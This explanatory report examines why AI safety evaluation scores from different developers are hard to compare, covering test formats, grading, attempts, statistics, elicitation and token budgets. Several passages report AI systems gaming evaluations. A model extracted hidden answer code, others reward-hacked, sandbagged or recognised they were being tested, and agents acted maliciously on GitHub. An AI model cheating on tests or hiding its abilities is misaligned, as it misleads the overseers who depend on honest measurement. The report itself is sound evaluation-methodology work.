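# Making AI Safety Evaluation Results Comparable Across Developers

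## What a safety test result is, and why two of them may not compare

AI safety evaluations test whether an AI model could cause serious harm. Some measure what a model can do, such as help a user make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others measure how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives the people it works for. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run these tests and publish results when they release a model. But each company chooses its own tests and how to run them, so an outsider comparing two published results often cannot tell which model is more dangerous. Two results are comparable when the difference between them comes from the models and not from how each team tested them.

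### Model reports and the tests in them

Developers publish their results in a model report, a document released with a new model that many call a system card or model card. They cite these results to support important claims about risk. But in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for model reports, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found little consistency in the detail these reports give about how the tests were run.

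A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. It is often a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with fixed grading rules. An alignment evaluation, which some sources call a propensity evaluation, measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The model's best performance matters on a capability test, because a model that can design a working attack under favourable conditions has that ability, however often it fails under poor ones. An alignment test measures how often a behaviour occurs, so a tester who pushes the model towards lying changes the quantity being measured.

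Both kinds measure proxies for harm rather than harm itself, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out. To judge whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack, testers check whether it gives sound laboratory protocols, or they run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. A high score on the protocols doesn't show whether the same information was easy to find online, or whether a person who had it could carry out the attack.

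### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

Developers do much of the testing themselves and bring in outsiders for part of it. OpenAI describes three kinds of outside work: independent evaluations in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of the company's own methods, and probing by subject experts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates assessors who use their own methods from those who lend a developer extra expertise or staff. A statement that "third parties tested the model" can therefore mean that outsiders made a second, independent measurement or that they helped with the developer's own.

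Governments also run tests. An international network of public bodies that work on AI measurement has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The American centre sits in the Commerce Department, though its staff also report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, says that outside testing can provide only a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses, and that the science is still too new to certify that the system is safe.

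Outside testers depend on developers for access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers now get days with a model where they once had weeks, and that they often share a single connection with a cap on use. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) relayed reports that the British institute would not receive the two companies' new models at all. A team with three days and a usage cap may report a lower score than the developer did for the same model simply because it had less access.

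These tests most immediately inform the developer's own decisions. Many large developers have a safety framework, a published policy that names capability thresholds. These are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger protections, and it uses its test results to judge whether a new model has reached one.

Governments have also begun to base decisions on test results. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, security agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The scheme is voluntary, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial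 Intelligence* (2026) notes that the same administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation.

### What goes into a score

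A score is the joint product of at least seven conditions:

score = f(model version, items, scoring, elicitation, scaffold, budget, safeguards)

A reader wants to learn about the model. The testing team settles most of the rest. Suppose that two invented developers, A and B, each report 40% on a hacking test of the same name, which has 100 tasks. Behind the two figures lie these conditions:

| Condition | Developer A | Developer B |
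|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version on sale | A version from six weeks before release |
| Items: the tasks in the test | All 100 tasks | 80 tasks; the other 20 would not run on B's machines |
| Scoring: the rule that turns outputs into marks | A task counts if the only attempt succeeds | A task counts if any attempt succeeds |
| Elicitation: the work of drawing out an ability | A standard prompt | Two weeks of improving prompts |
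| Scaffold: software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop | A bare command line | Hacking tools, notes and automatic retries |
| Budget: the tokens (units of text), attempts, time or money allowed | One attempt per task | Ten attempts per task |
| Safeguards: refusal training, filters and monitors against harmful use | On | Off |

We can calculate how much some of these differences could affect a score if we hold the others equal. B's model solved 32 of 80 tasks. Its score on the full 100-task test would be between 32%, if it failed all 20 missing tasks, and 52%, if it solved them all.

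The ten attempts make a larger difference. Suppose that B's model has the same chance p of solving any task on one attempt, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in ten is then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 40% when p is about 5%, so the model would score about 5% under A's rule. Suppose instead that the model always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The extra attempts then add nothing, and A's rule also gives 40%. B's published 40% is therefore consistent with any score from about 5% to 40% under A's rule.

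Safeguards can lower A's score. If A's model refused 30 of the tasks and the grader marked each refusal as a failure, the model solved 40 of the 70 tasks it tried, or 57%. McCaslin and colleagues warn that results taken only with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody bypassed them.

No formula corrects for differences in the prompts or the scaffold. B's two weeks of work may have added two points or thirty, and a reader could find out only from B's records or a new run. B also tested an early version, and the model it released may be better or worse. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, cautions that even the same underlying model may have materially different capabilities depending on which company serves it, for example because some companies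 compress it or limit how much text it can take in.

Most of the known differences suggest that A's model is more capable, because it reached 40% with less help and with its safeguards on. But B's older version could suggest the opposite. A reader with only the two model reports might not know about any of these differences.

### When a reader may call two models equally able

Some test conditions can differ. The International Network separates the grading of outputs from their generation. Grading should always use the same criteria and the same graders, because otherwise the comparison partly measures differences in grading. The tasks must also match, or readers must at least be able to identify the results for the tasks that both developers ran.

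It is harder to compare how the outputs were produced, because "equally able" can mean two things. It can mean that the models do equally well under one fixed set of prompts, tools and budget. This rules out differences in set-up, but it may underrate a model that the shared prompt suits badly. It can also mean that the models do equally well at their best, in which case each team should tune its set-up to its own model. The second meaning usually matters more for dangerous capabilities, because a determined attacker will also tune the set-up. That comparison is valid only if both teams tried about equally hard, so readers need to know which prompts and tools each team used, and how many attempts and tokens. Under either meaning, both tests should be run with the safeguards off and on the version of the model that the claim is about.

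Even when test conditions match, chance still affects scores. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 out of 100. The 95% confidence interval for the lower score, the range that repeated tests with similar questions would be expected to give, runs from 74 to 89, so there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. By the same kind of calculation, a score of 40 out of 100 gives a range of roughly 31% to 50%. If A and B had been tested under the same conditions, a reader could say that this test did not show a difference between them, which is a weaker claim than saying they are equal. With 1,000 tasks, the range would narrow to about 37% to 43%, and the claim would be more informative.

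Interpreting a score also requires assuming that the model did the task as intended and did its best. Reward hacking breaks the first assumption because the model earns credit through a shortcut, such as finding a solution file in the test environment. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, breaks the second. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, may change its behaviour in either direction. This matters most for alignment results, which are meant to measure ordinary behaviour. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the independent evaluator METR, told Axios that models now cheat more and increasingly learn when they are being evaluated. Two identical scores may therefore involve different amounts of reward hacking, sandbagging and evaluation awareness, and only someone who has read the transcripts can say how much.

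### Four things an outsider may want to compare

The scores compared so far matter most directly to customers and rival developers, who need them measured under different conditions. A bank that wants a model to look for security holes in its own network cares how the product performs with its filters on and its usual software around it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) makes the general point that people use applications built on models, and encounter both the features and the risks in those applications. For the bank, A's 40% is a fair guide and B's is nearly useless. A rival developer who wants to know how far a competitor's technology has come needs the result with safeguards off and a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability.

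Regulators mostly need to compare conclusions about risk. A conclusion combines a score with a threshold, an account of who might do harm and how, and a judgement about the protections in place. Even if A and B agreed on every condition of the test, A could announce that 40% crosses its threshold and B that it does not. Two developers may also both report "low risk" for models with very different abilities, because one of them relies on strong safeguards. The American cyber benchmark would compare every participating developer's model with one threshold, which would solve part of the problem for the officials who can see the benchmark, but not for customers and the public, who cannot. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published even the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

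Trends over time matter to anyone who has to prepare, including governments, the makers of defensive tools and the public. McCaslin and colleagues count lead time among the main benefits of published results. A trend is easier for the industry to produce than a comparison of scores, because one developer can do it alone by repeating the same test in the same way on each new model. If A's models went from 20% to 40% under fixed conditions, that rise is informative whatever B did. If the conditions changed, the rise may not reflect any improvement. In the arithmetic above, a model that never improved could go from 5% to 40% because its testers raised the number of attempts from one to ten. Trends also become uninformative when the best models all score near the top of a test, because further progress no longer shows.

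The quality of testing reflects the developer rather than the model. The public has perhaps the strongest interest in knowing it, since most people cannot rerun a test and have to decide whom to believe. Regulators need to know it for the same reason, and so does a careful developer whose rivals may be saving money on their tests. Quality also affects how to read every other comparison. A team that works hard to draw out a dangerous ability tends to report a higher score than a careless team with the same model, so a reader who ranks developers by score alone will mark down the more careful one. Good documentation helps, but it does not make a weak test stronger. The surest check is a second measurement by somebody else, which is rare. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected public results on benchmarks of all kinds and found that only one party had reported a score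 for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

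## Differences in the test itself and in how it is scored

The invented developers A and B ran different tasks under one name and counted attempts differently. Real developers also use different answer formats and graders, and handle broken questions differently. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between one model and its successor, as happened with one of the best-known tests of biological ability.

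### One virology test in three forms

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own lab experience. After review, 322 remained, and 221 of those include an image. A question can be single-answer, where the model picks the one correct option; multiple-response, where it must pick every correct option and no wrong one; or open-ended, where it writes an answer and a grader marks it against a rubric.

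SecureBio recommends the multiple-response form. OpenAI published its o3 report in April 2025, before that recommendation appeared, and used the single-answer form with an early set of questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), an audit of three developers' reports, compares OpenAI's result with the one SecureBio later obtained. Newer models have long since overtaken o1 and o3, which are only an example of method here.

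| Version of the test | o1 | o3 | Expert virologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer, early question set | 59% | 59% | No score |
| Multiple-response | 35% | 44% | 22% |

SecureBio's figures show that o3 was clearly better at virology than the model before it, but a reader of OpenAI's report would conclude that there was no improvement.

The harder form can widen the gap between two models. Suppose that each question has four statements, and that a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all four right on 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the questions. A model that is right 95% of the time gets 81%, so a 5-point gap on single statements becomes a gap of about 15 points on the test. Guessing also helps less. Picking one of four options at random succeeds 25% of the time, but ticking a random set of boxes succeeds only about 7% of the time, because there are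 15 ways to tick at least one of four boxes.

Different question formats also measure different abilities. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos, and then to choose it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who fail the first question will pass the second. But open questions aren't always the hardest. On the virology test, models did worse at selecting all the correct options than at writing free answers, according to Ho and Berg (2025) in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI.

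The human baseline also applies to only one form of the test. SecureBio's experts, with access to the internet, scored 22.1% on multiple-response questions in their own specialities. o3 scored about twice that on the same form. Comparing the experts' 22.1% with OpenAI's 59%, which came from the single-answer form, would put the ratio at nearly three. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro also used the single-answer form but included no human score. Reed and colleagues added the multiple-response baseline to Google's chart because it was the only one they had, and they warned readers of the mismatch.

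Some developers drop part of the test. A model that cannot read images can take only the text questions, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) excludes 172 of 279 questions for its text-only version. The remaining 107 cannot be the same set as SecureBio's original text-only questions, which numbered 101 out of 322. Reflection AI gives an expert score of 21.1% for its own subset, so readers can compare the model and the experts on the same questions. The model's score is still not comparable with one from the full test, because the image questions also measure how well a model reads photographs and diagrams.

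### Graders, refusals and broken questions

ProtocolQA tests whether models can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI replaced the test's multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones and said so clearly in the o3 report. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers without judgement, but open-ended answers need a grader, either a person or another model. A reader who wants to compare OpenAI's score with another developer's must therefore also know how the grader behaves.

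If a model answers 40% of questions correctly, a lenient grader that accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones would give it a score of 44% (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.10). A strict grader that accepts 85% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones would give it 35%. This difference comes entirely from the grading, and it is as large as the one SecureBio found between o1 and o3.

The grading criteria can matter more than the grader's accuracy. METR, which tests models on software tasks with automatic checks, found that models score substantially lower when graders judge the work as a whole. Code can pass every automatic check and still need changes before a colleague would accept it.

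Scoring refusals as failures understates ability, as with the invented developer A above. Leaving them out also distorts the score, because a model is most likely to refuse the most openly dangerous questions, so the score then mainly reflects the less openly dangerous ones. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state how many results were compromised by refusals. With that number, a reader can at least work out the score under both rules.

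Broken questions are common enough that OpenAI treats them as a standard risk. Its examples include wrong answer keys, ambiguous prompts, missing files and unreliable tools. If 10 out of 100 questions have wrong keys, a model that answers everything correctly scores 90%, but a developer that removes those questions reports 100%. If a team reviews only its model's failures, its corrections can only raise the score, because it will find good answers that were marked wrong and miss bad answers that were marked right.

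### How many attempts count

Developer B counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Testers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 10% of the time on one attempt therefore reaches 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, on ten.

Real attempts are rarely so independent, because a model tends to find some tasks easy and others impossible. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved each task in the mixed third half the time, it would score 50% with one attempt per task and about 67% with ten. For ten attempts, the formula with p = 50% predicts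 99.9%. A reader therefore cannot convert one developer's pass@10 into another's pass@1 without results for each task.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the mathematics test's 48 hardest problems at least once in ten runs. All runs of every model up to then had solved a combined 42%. Ten runs brought one model close to that total, but most of the problems remained unsolved despite repeated attempts.

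The better measure depends on the danger. Someone attacking a computer network can often check whether an attempt worked and easily try again, so pass@k describes the threat better. In a laboratory, a failed attempt may use up scarce material or attract attention, so the first attempt matters more. OpenAI suggests that evaluators also consider the expected cost of each success. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time needs ten attempts on average, so at $50 per attempt, each success costs about $500. This figure allows a fairer comparison between a cheap model that often fails and an expensive one that rarely does.

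### How much of a score is chance

The width of a score's confidence interval depends on its standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample of questions to another. For a proportion p measured on n questions, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of bioweapons knowledge with 33 questions. If a model scores 60% on a test of this length, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 33), or about 8.5 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 17 points, so the result is consistent with a true score anywhere from 43% to 77%.

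A comparison of two models is less certain still, because both scores vary. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For two scores near 60% on 33 questions, that is about 12 points, with a 95% margin of about 24. If one developer reported 60% and another 80%, the gap would not be reliable evidence that the second model knew more. To reduce the margin to 5 points, each developer would need about 740 questions.

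The same arithmetic weakens the contrast in the virology results. If both versions had about 322 questions, the margin of error on the difference between o1 and o3 was between 7 and 8 points. SecureBio's 9-point gap is just outside that margin, but OpenAI's tie is consistent with a real gap of up to 7 points in either direction. Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer form may have been too easy to show o3's progress. That is plausible, but chance could explain part of the disagreement.

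Comparing two models question by question takes less work than writing hundreds of new questions, and an analyst can do it if both models answer the same ones. Much of the variation then cancels out, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. This requires each developer to release its model's score on every question. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models ten times on each of eight tests. Repeated runs like these average out a model's inconsistency from one run to the next, but they cannot make up for a small set of questions.

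### Successes that the model did not earn

The largest documented effects of scoring come from reward hacking. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the task length, in hours of work for a human expert, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR runs each task six times, then uses software and people to flag runs in which the model may have taken a shortcut. Several human reviewers decide whether to change the scores.

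OpenAI reports that this review cut GPT-5.4's estimated horizon by more than half, from roughly 13 hours to about 6, because METR disallowed successes that came from reward hacking. METR's original results showed horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, a developer that ran the same tasks but skipped the review would appear to be more than four months ahead.

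The problem soon became worse. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
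| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The results differ so much because a capable model's estimate depends largely on a few long tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of these tasks. Counting those attempts as failures could understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the work without cheating. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend when it judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so two teams with the same rule for cheating could still disallow different numbers of successes.

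The human baseline for this measure is also uncertain. METR bases most of its task lengths on the average time of the people who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, took account of the people who failed, which raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error in the human baseline that affects all models alike has little effect on a trend within one series, but it matters far more when a reader compares models that two organisations have measured against different groups of people.

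### Contamination and saturation

A test is contaminated when its questions, answers or close variants of them appear in a model's training data, or when the model finds them by searching the web during the test. The model's score then partly reflects memory or retrieval. Because developers train on different data, a public test may have leaked into one model's training data but not another's, and identical scores would then represent different abilities.

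Contamination can also be hard to foresee. On one FrontierMath problem, GPT-5.4 appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about and that let it skip much of the intended work. SecureBio tried to limit the risk by asking for questions whose answers people could not find online.

OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks. Models are less likely to have trained on such tasks, but comparison is harder because rival developers cannot run private tests. An outside organisation could hold the questions and test every model itself. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and runs openly available models only through providers that agree to retain no data.

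A test is saturated when the best models all score near the top, but sources use the word loosely. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 described the virology test as saturated because the model had passed the expert score. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the highest score on the test at the time was only 43.8%. Passing the expert score is important for judging risk, but the test can still rank models as long as they have room to score higher.

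A test's tasks can also be too easy to measure more capable models reliably. In May 2026, METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. The second half of the update's title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

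Replacing a saturated test makes it possible to distinguish new models again, but their results can't be compared with old ones unless somebody retests the older models, as METR did after an earlier expansion of its tasks. Developers face the same problem with their own tests. In its report on GPT-5.4, OpenAI said it had introduced harder tests of disallowed content because the earlier ones had become "relatively saturated". It also warned that its figures for older models came from their latest versions and might differ from those it published at launch. A rival's model that readers could once have compared with OpenAI's on the old test has no score on the new one.

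### How little of the biological evidence overlaps

These problems arise only when two developers have tried to run the same test. In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed the biological-risk tests of eight developers and found that this was uncommon. They counted a test as a benchmark only if it had closed questions and automatic grading, and they considered this the only kind of test that readers could easily compare across developers.

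| Developer and model | Biological-risk tests | Benchmarks among them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 4 | 2 (50%) |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 (80%) |

The three developers therefore reported 19 tests, of which 10 were benchmarks. Google ran half as many tests as Anthropic and relied mostly on multiple-choice questions, so its high share does not mean that it tested more thoroughly. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 but gave almost no detail. Ho and Berg found no published information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had run such tests.

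Even the 10 benchmarks overlapped less than their names suggest. The Virology Capabilities Test appeared in all three reports, but OpenAI and Google used the single-answer form and Anthropic used the multiple-response form. Anthropic and Google both ran parts of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, while OpenAI used its own open-ended version of ProtocolQA, one of those parts. Ho and Berg judged LAB-Bench largely saturated by then, so the tests that developers shared most closely were among the least useful for telling their models apart.

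The other nine tests included expert probing, trials of whether the model helped people plan an attack, and written answers that people graded. These may reflect the real danger more closely than a multiple-choice test does, but readers often could not interpret the results even for one model. In one of Anthropic's trials, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score, or 125%. Anthropic did not state in the report whether a score could exceed 100%. Outsiders also could not tell how o4-mini would have done on that trial, although Ho and Berg considered it broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4.

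## How hard the testers tried to draw out the ability

Two developers can run the same questions with the same grader and still get different scores from equally able models if one team works harder to get good answers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do describes only a test configuration unless it explains how the testers elicited the model's abilities.

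Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities, can make a large difference to its measured performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which elicitation improved performance by about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. AISI adopted a checklist for this work in 2025.

### From a first prompt to a model without safeguards

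Suppose a team wants to know whether a model can break into a small computer network. The team starts with a plain instruction and reads the transcripts of a few runs. The model may have misread the task, used the wrong format or given up early, so the team rewrites the prompt, perhaps telling the model to plan the attack in stages and check its work.

The team then adjusts the settings. Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. More effort generally improves performance but costs more. The team can also raise the token limit so that a long attack doesn't stop halfway, allow more attempts, and improve the scaffold, for example by adding hacking tools.

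Models can also score higher when they are told whether their answers are right. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Repeated answers added 9.3 points to the score without this feedback and 25.2 points with it. Testers should provide the feedback if the attacker would have it, as a hacker usually would.

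Testers can draw out more of a model's ability by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. This can teach the model to use the test's tools properly or to stop refusing. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights (its internal parameters) or to a fine-tuning service, so outside testers often cannot do it.

Finally, the team can test a version of the model without safeguards. Some developers train a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests, and they can switch off the filters around it. The UK AI Security Institute disables developers' cyber filters to measure a model's maximum ability, and describes this as common practice. Such tests carry risks. In one, where the institute had also allowed internet access, AI agents carried out malicious activity on GitHub, a real platform for software developers.

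### Why weak effort makes a model look safe

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or it may have an ability that the testers did not draw out. Weak effort by testers therefore tends to make a model look less dangerous than it is.

A developer may have little reason to try harder to draw out a model's abilities. If the model reaches a capability threshold, the developer's own safety framework requires stronger protections, which cost money and can delay a release. More elicitation also costs money, and it can only make reaching the threshold more likely. Even an honest team with a deadline may stop once the score is comfortably below the threshold. These incentives do not show that any particular developer has held back.

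Developers also have incentives to try harder, because they want to know what their products can do and an outside tester may embarrass them by finding abilities they missed. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure and says it gives outside evaluators specific guidance on getting the strongest performance from its models.

Safety frameworks may not specify how much effort is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one that promised prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, and scored it 50% on this point because the developer had not shown that its efforts would match a real attacker's. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators require developers to justify their assumption that elicitation was adequate, and to halt development if they cannot. It also argues that many assumptions behind AI evaluations cannot currently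 be well justified, so enforcing this rule strictly could stop much of the industry.

### Tuning on some questions and reporting on others

Elicitation can also make a score too high if the team tunes its prompts on the same questions it uses for the reported score. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on a 100-question test, and each prompt gives the model a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. The scores will still vary by luck, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The best of the 20 will be, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above 50%, so the team would report about 59%. On 100 new questions, the same prompt would score about 50%.

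Real prompts often succeed and fail on the same questions, which reduces this inflation. Hints written for particular questions can increase it.

The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three sets that do not overlap:

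| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 questions | Reading the model's answers closely and experimenting by hand |
| Tuning | 70–80% of questions | Comparing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of questions | Producing the reported score, once tuning is over |

A team with 100 questions might explore with 4, tune on 72 and report its score on the other 24, which it should not look at during tuning. It should also keep a log of every setting it tried, which ones it discarded and why it chose the final one. Readers could then compare logs from two developers and see, for example, that one tried 3 prompts and the other tried 300.

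The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, because the number of tuning questions matters more than their share. On a small test, the split makes the reported score much less precise. A score of 60% on all 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, but the same score on a quarter of the questions has a margin of about 11 points. A quarter of Anthropic's 33-question bioweapons test is about eight questions, which would give a margin of roughly 34 points for the same score. A developer with such a short test would need to write more questions or tune on other material.

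The Network tells evaluators to make and document their own split when a test does not come with one. Two developers who do this separately will report scores on different questions. They could avoid this by agreeing on one split in advance.

The document does not cover agentic tests, in which a model takes many steps with tools, although the Network says many of its practices apply to them. Some of these tests cannot be split because they consist of one long task.

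METR's 2024 guidelines for agentic tests also separated tuning tasks from those used for the final score. Testers were to sort failures by cause. If a bug cut off the instructions or the model refused on ethical grounds, they could fix the problem even during the final test, or count the run as a success. If the model reasoned wrongly about a difficult technical idea, they should try to fix this during tuning but count any remaining failures in the final score. They could stop tuning once they had dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important if new types kept appearing.

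This gave testers a stopping rule that did not depend on hours worked, but two teams could classify the same failure differently. METR described the recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

The guidelines also listed signs that someone might be gaming a test. For example, if the score falls substantially after researchers exclude or repeat faulty runs, they may have used their discretion to make the model look weaker.

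### Ten times the tokens

The token budget is the easiest part of elicitation to vary in a controlled way. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. It gave models up to 100 million tokens and recorded how far they got at each level of token use.

According to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. The 59% is almost certainly a relative increase. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the second-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps, or 50%, so neither it nor any weaker model could have gained 59 percentage points. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, or 69%, so to gain 59 points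 it would have had to complete only about three steps at 10 million tokens. If Opus 4.6 was the model that improved by 59%, it went from about 10 steps to 16, a rise of 19 percentage points.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the attack on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped at 10 million could truthfully report that its model had failed every time.

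AISI found a similar effect on shorter hacking tasks, for which it estimated time horizons at an 80% success rate. The best models' horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. If a safety framework set its threshold at eight hours, the token budget would determine whether these models crossed it. A fixed budget affects the longest tasks most, because a model typically needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and can need billions for a week's work.

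Two developers with equally able models could therefore reach opposite conclusions. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose developers A and B each have such a model and require stronger protections at a 20% success rate. A tests with 2 million tokens, reports 5% and releases its model as it is. B tests with 50 million, reports 30% and delays its release.

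AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points in this example. At 10 million tokens A would still report only about 17%, and its score would not reach the threshold until about 14 million. A reader who knew only the two scores would think B's model was six times as likely to succeed.

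Larger budgets do not help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published tests typically use with much larger ones, and averaged the results over six models:

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
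| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and gains on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely. AISI suggests extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an attack. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the typical budget.

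Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to keep a low token cap. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses 2.5 million tokens per task to track progress, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The low cap keeps results comparable between models, but it also makes recent progress look slower. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens, because newer models make better use of large budgets.

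### What one success costs

Cost per success takes both the budget and the success rate into account. For independent attempts that each cost c and succeed with probability p, its expected value is

c / p

Suppose a model attempts one difficult hacking task with three token limits. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so the example uses that price and scales it down for the smaller limits. The success rates are invented.

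| Token limit | Cost per attempt (c) | Success rate (p) | Cost per success | Cost per success with $200 of checking per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.40 | 0.5% | $80 | $40,080 |
| 20 million | $4 | 20% | $20 | $1,020 |
| 50 million | $10 | 25% | $40 | $840 |

The 50-million limit gives the highest success rate, but the 20-million limit gives the lowest cost per success if tokens are the only expense. AISI found the same pattern on its own difficult tasks, where the cost per success fell at first as the budget grew, then rose because runs that had already gone wrong kept using tokens. A developer that reported only the 2-million result would suggest that the model almost never completes the task, although an attacker could expect to complete it for $20.

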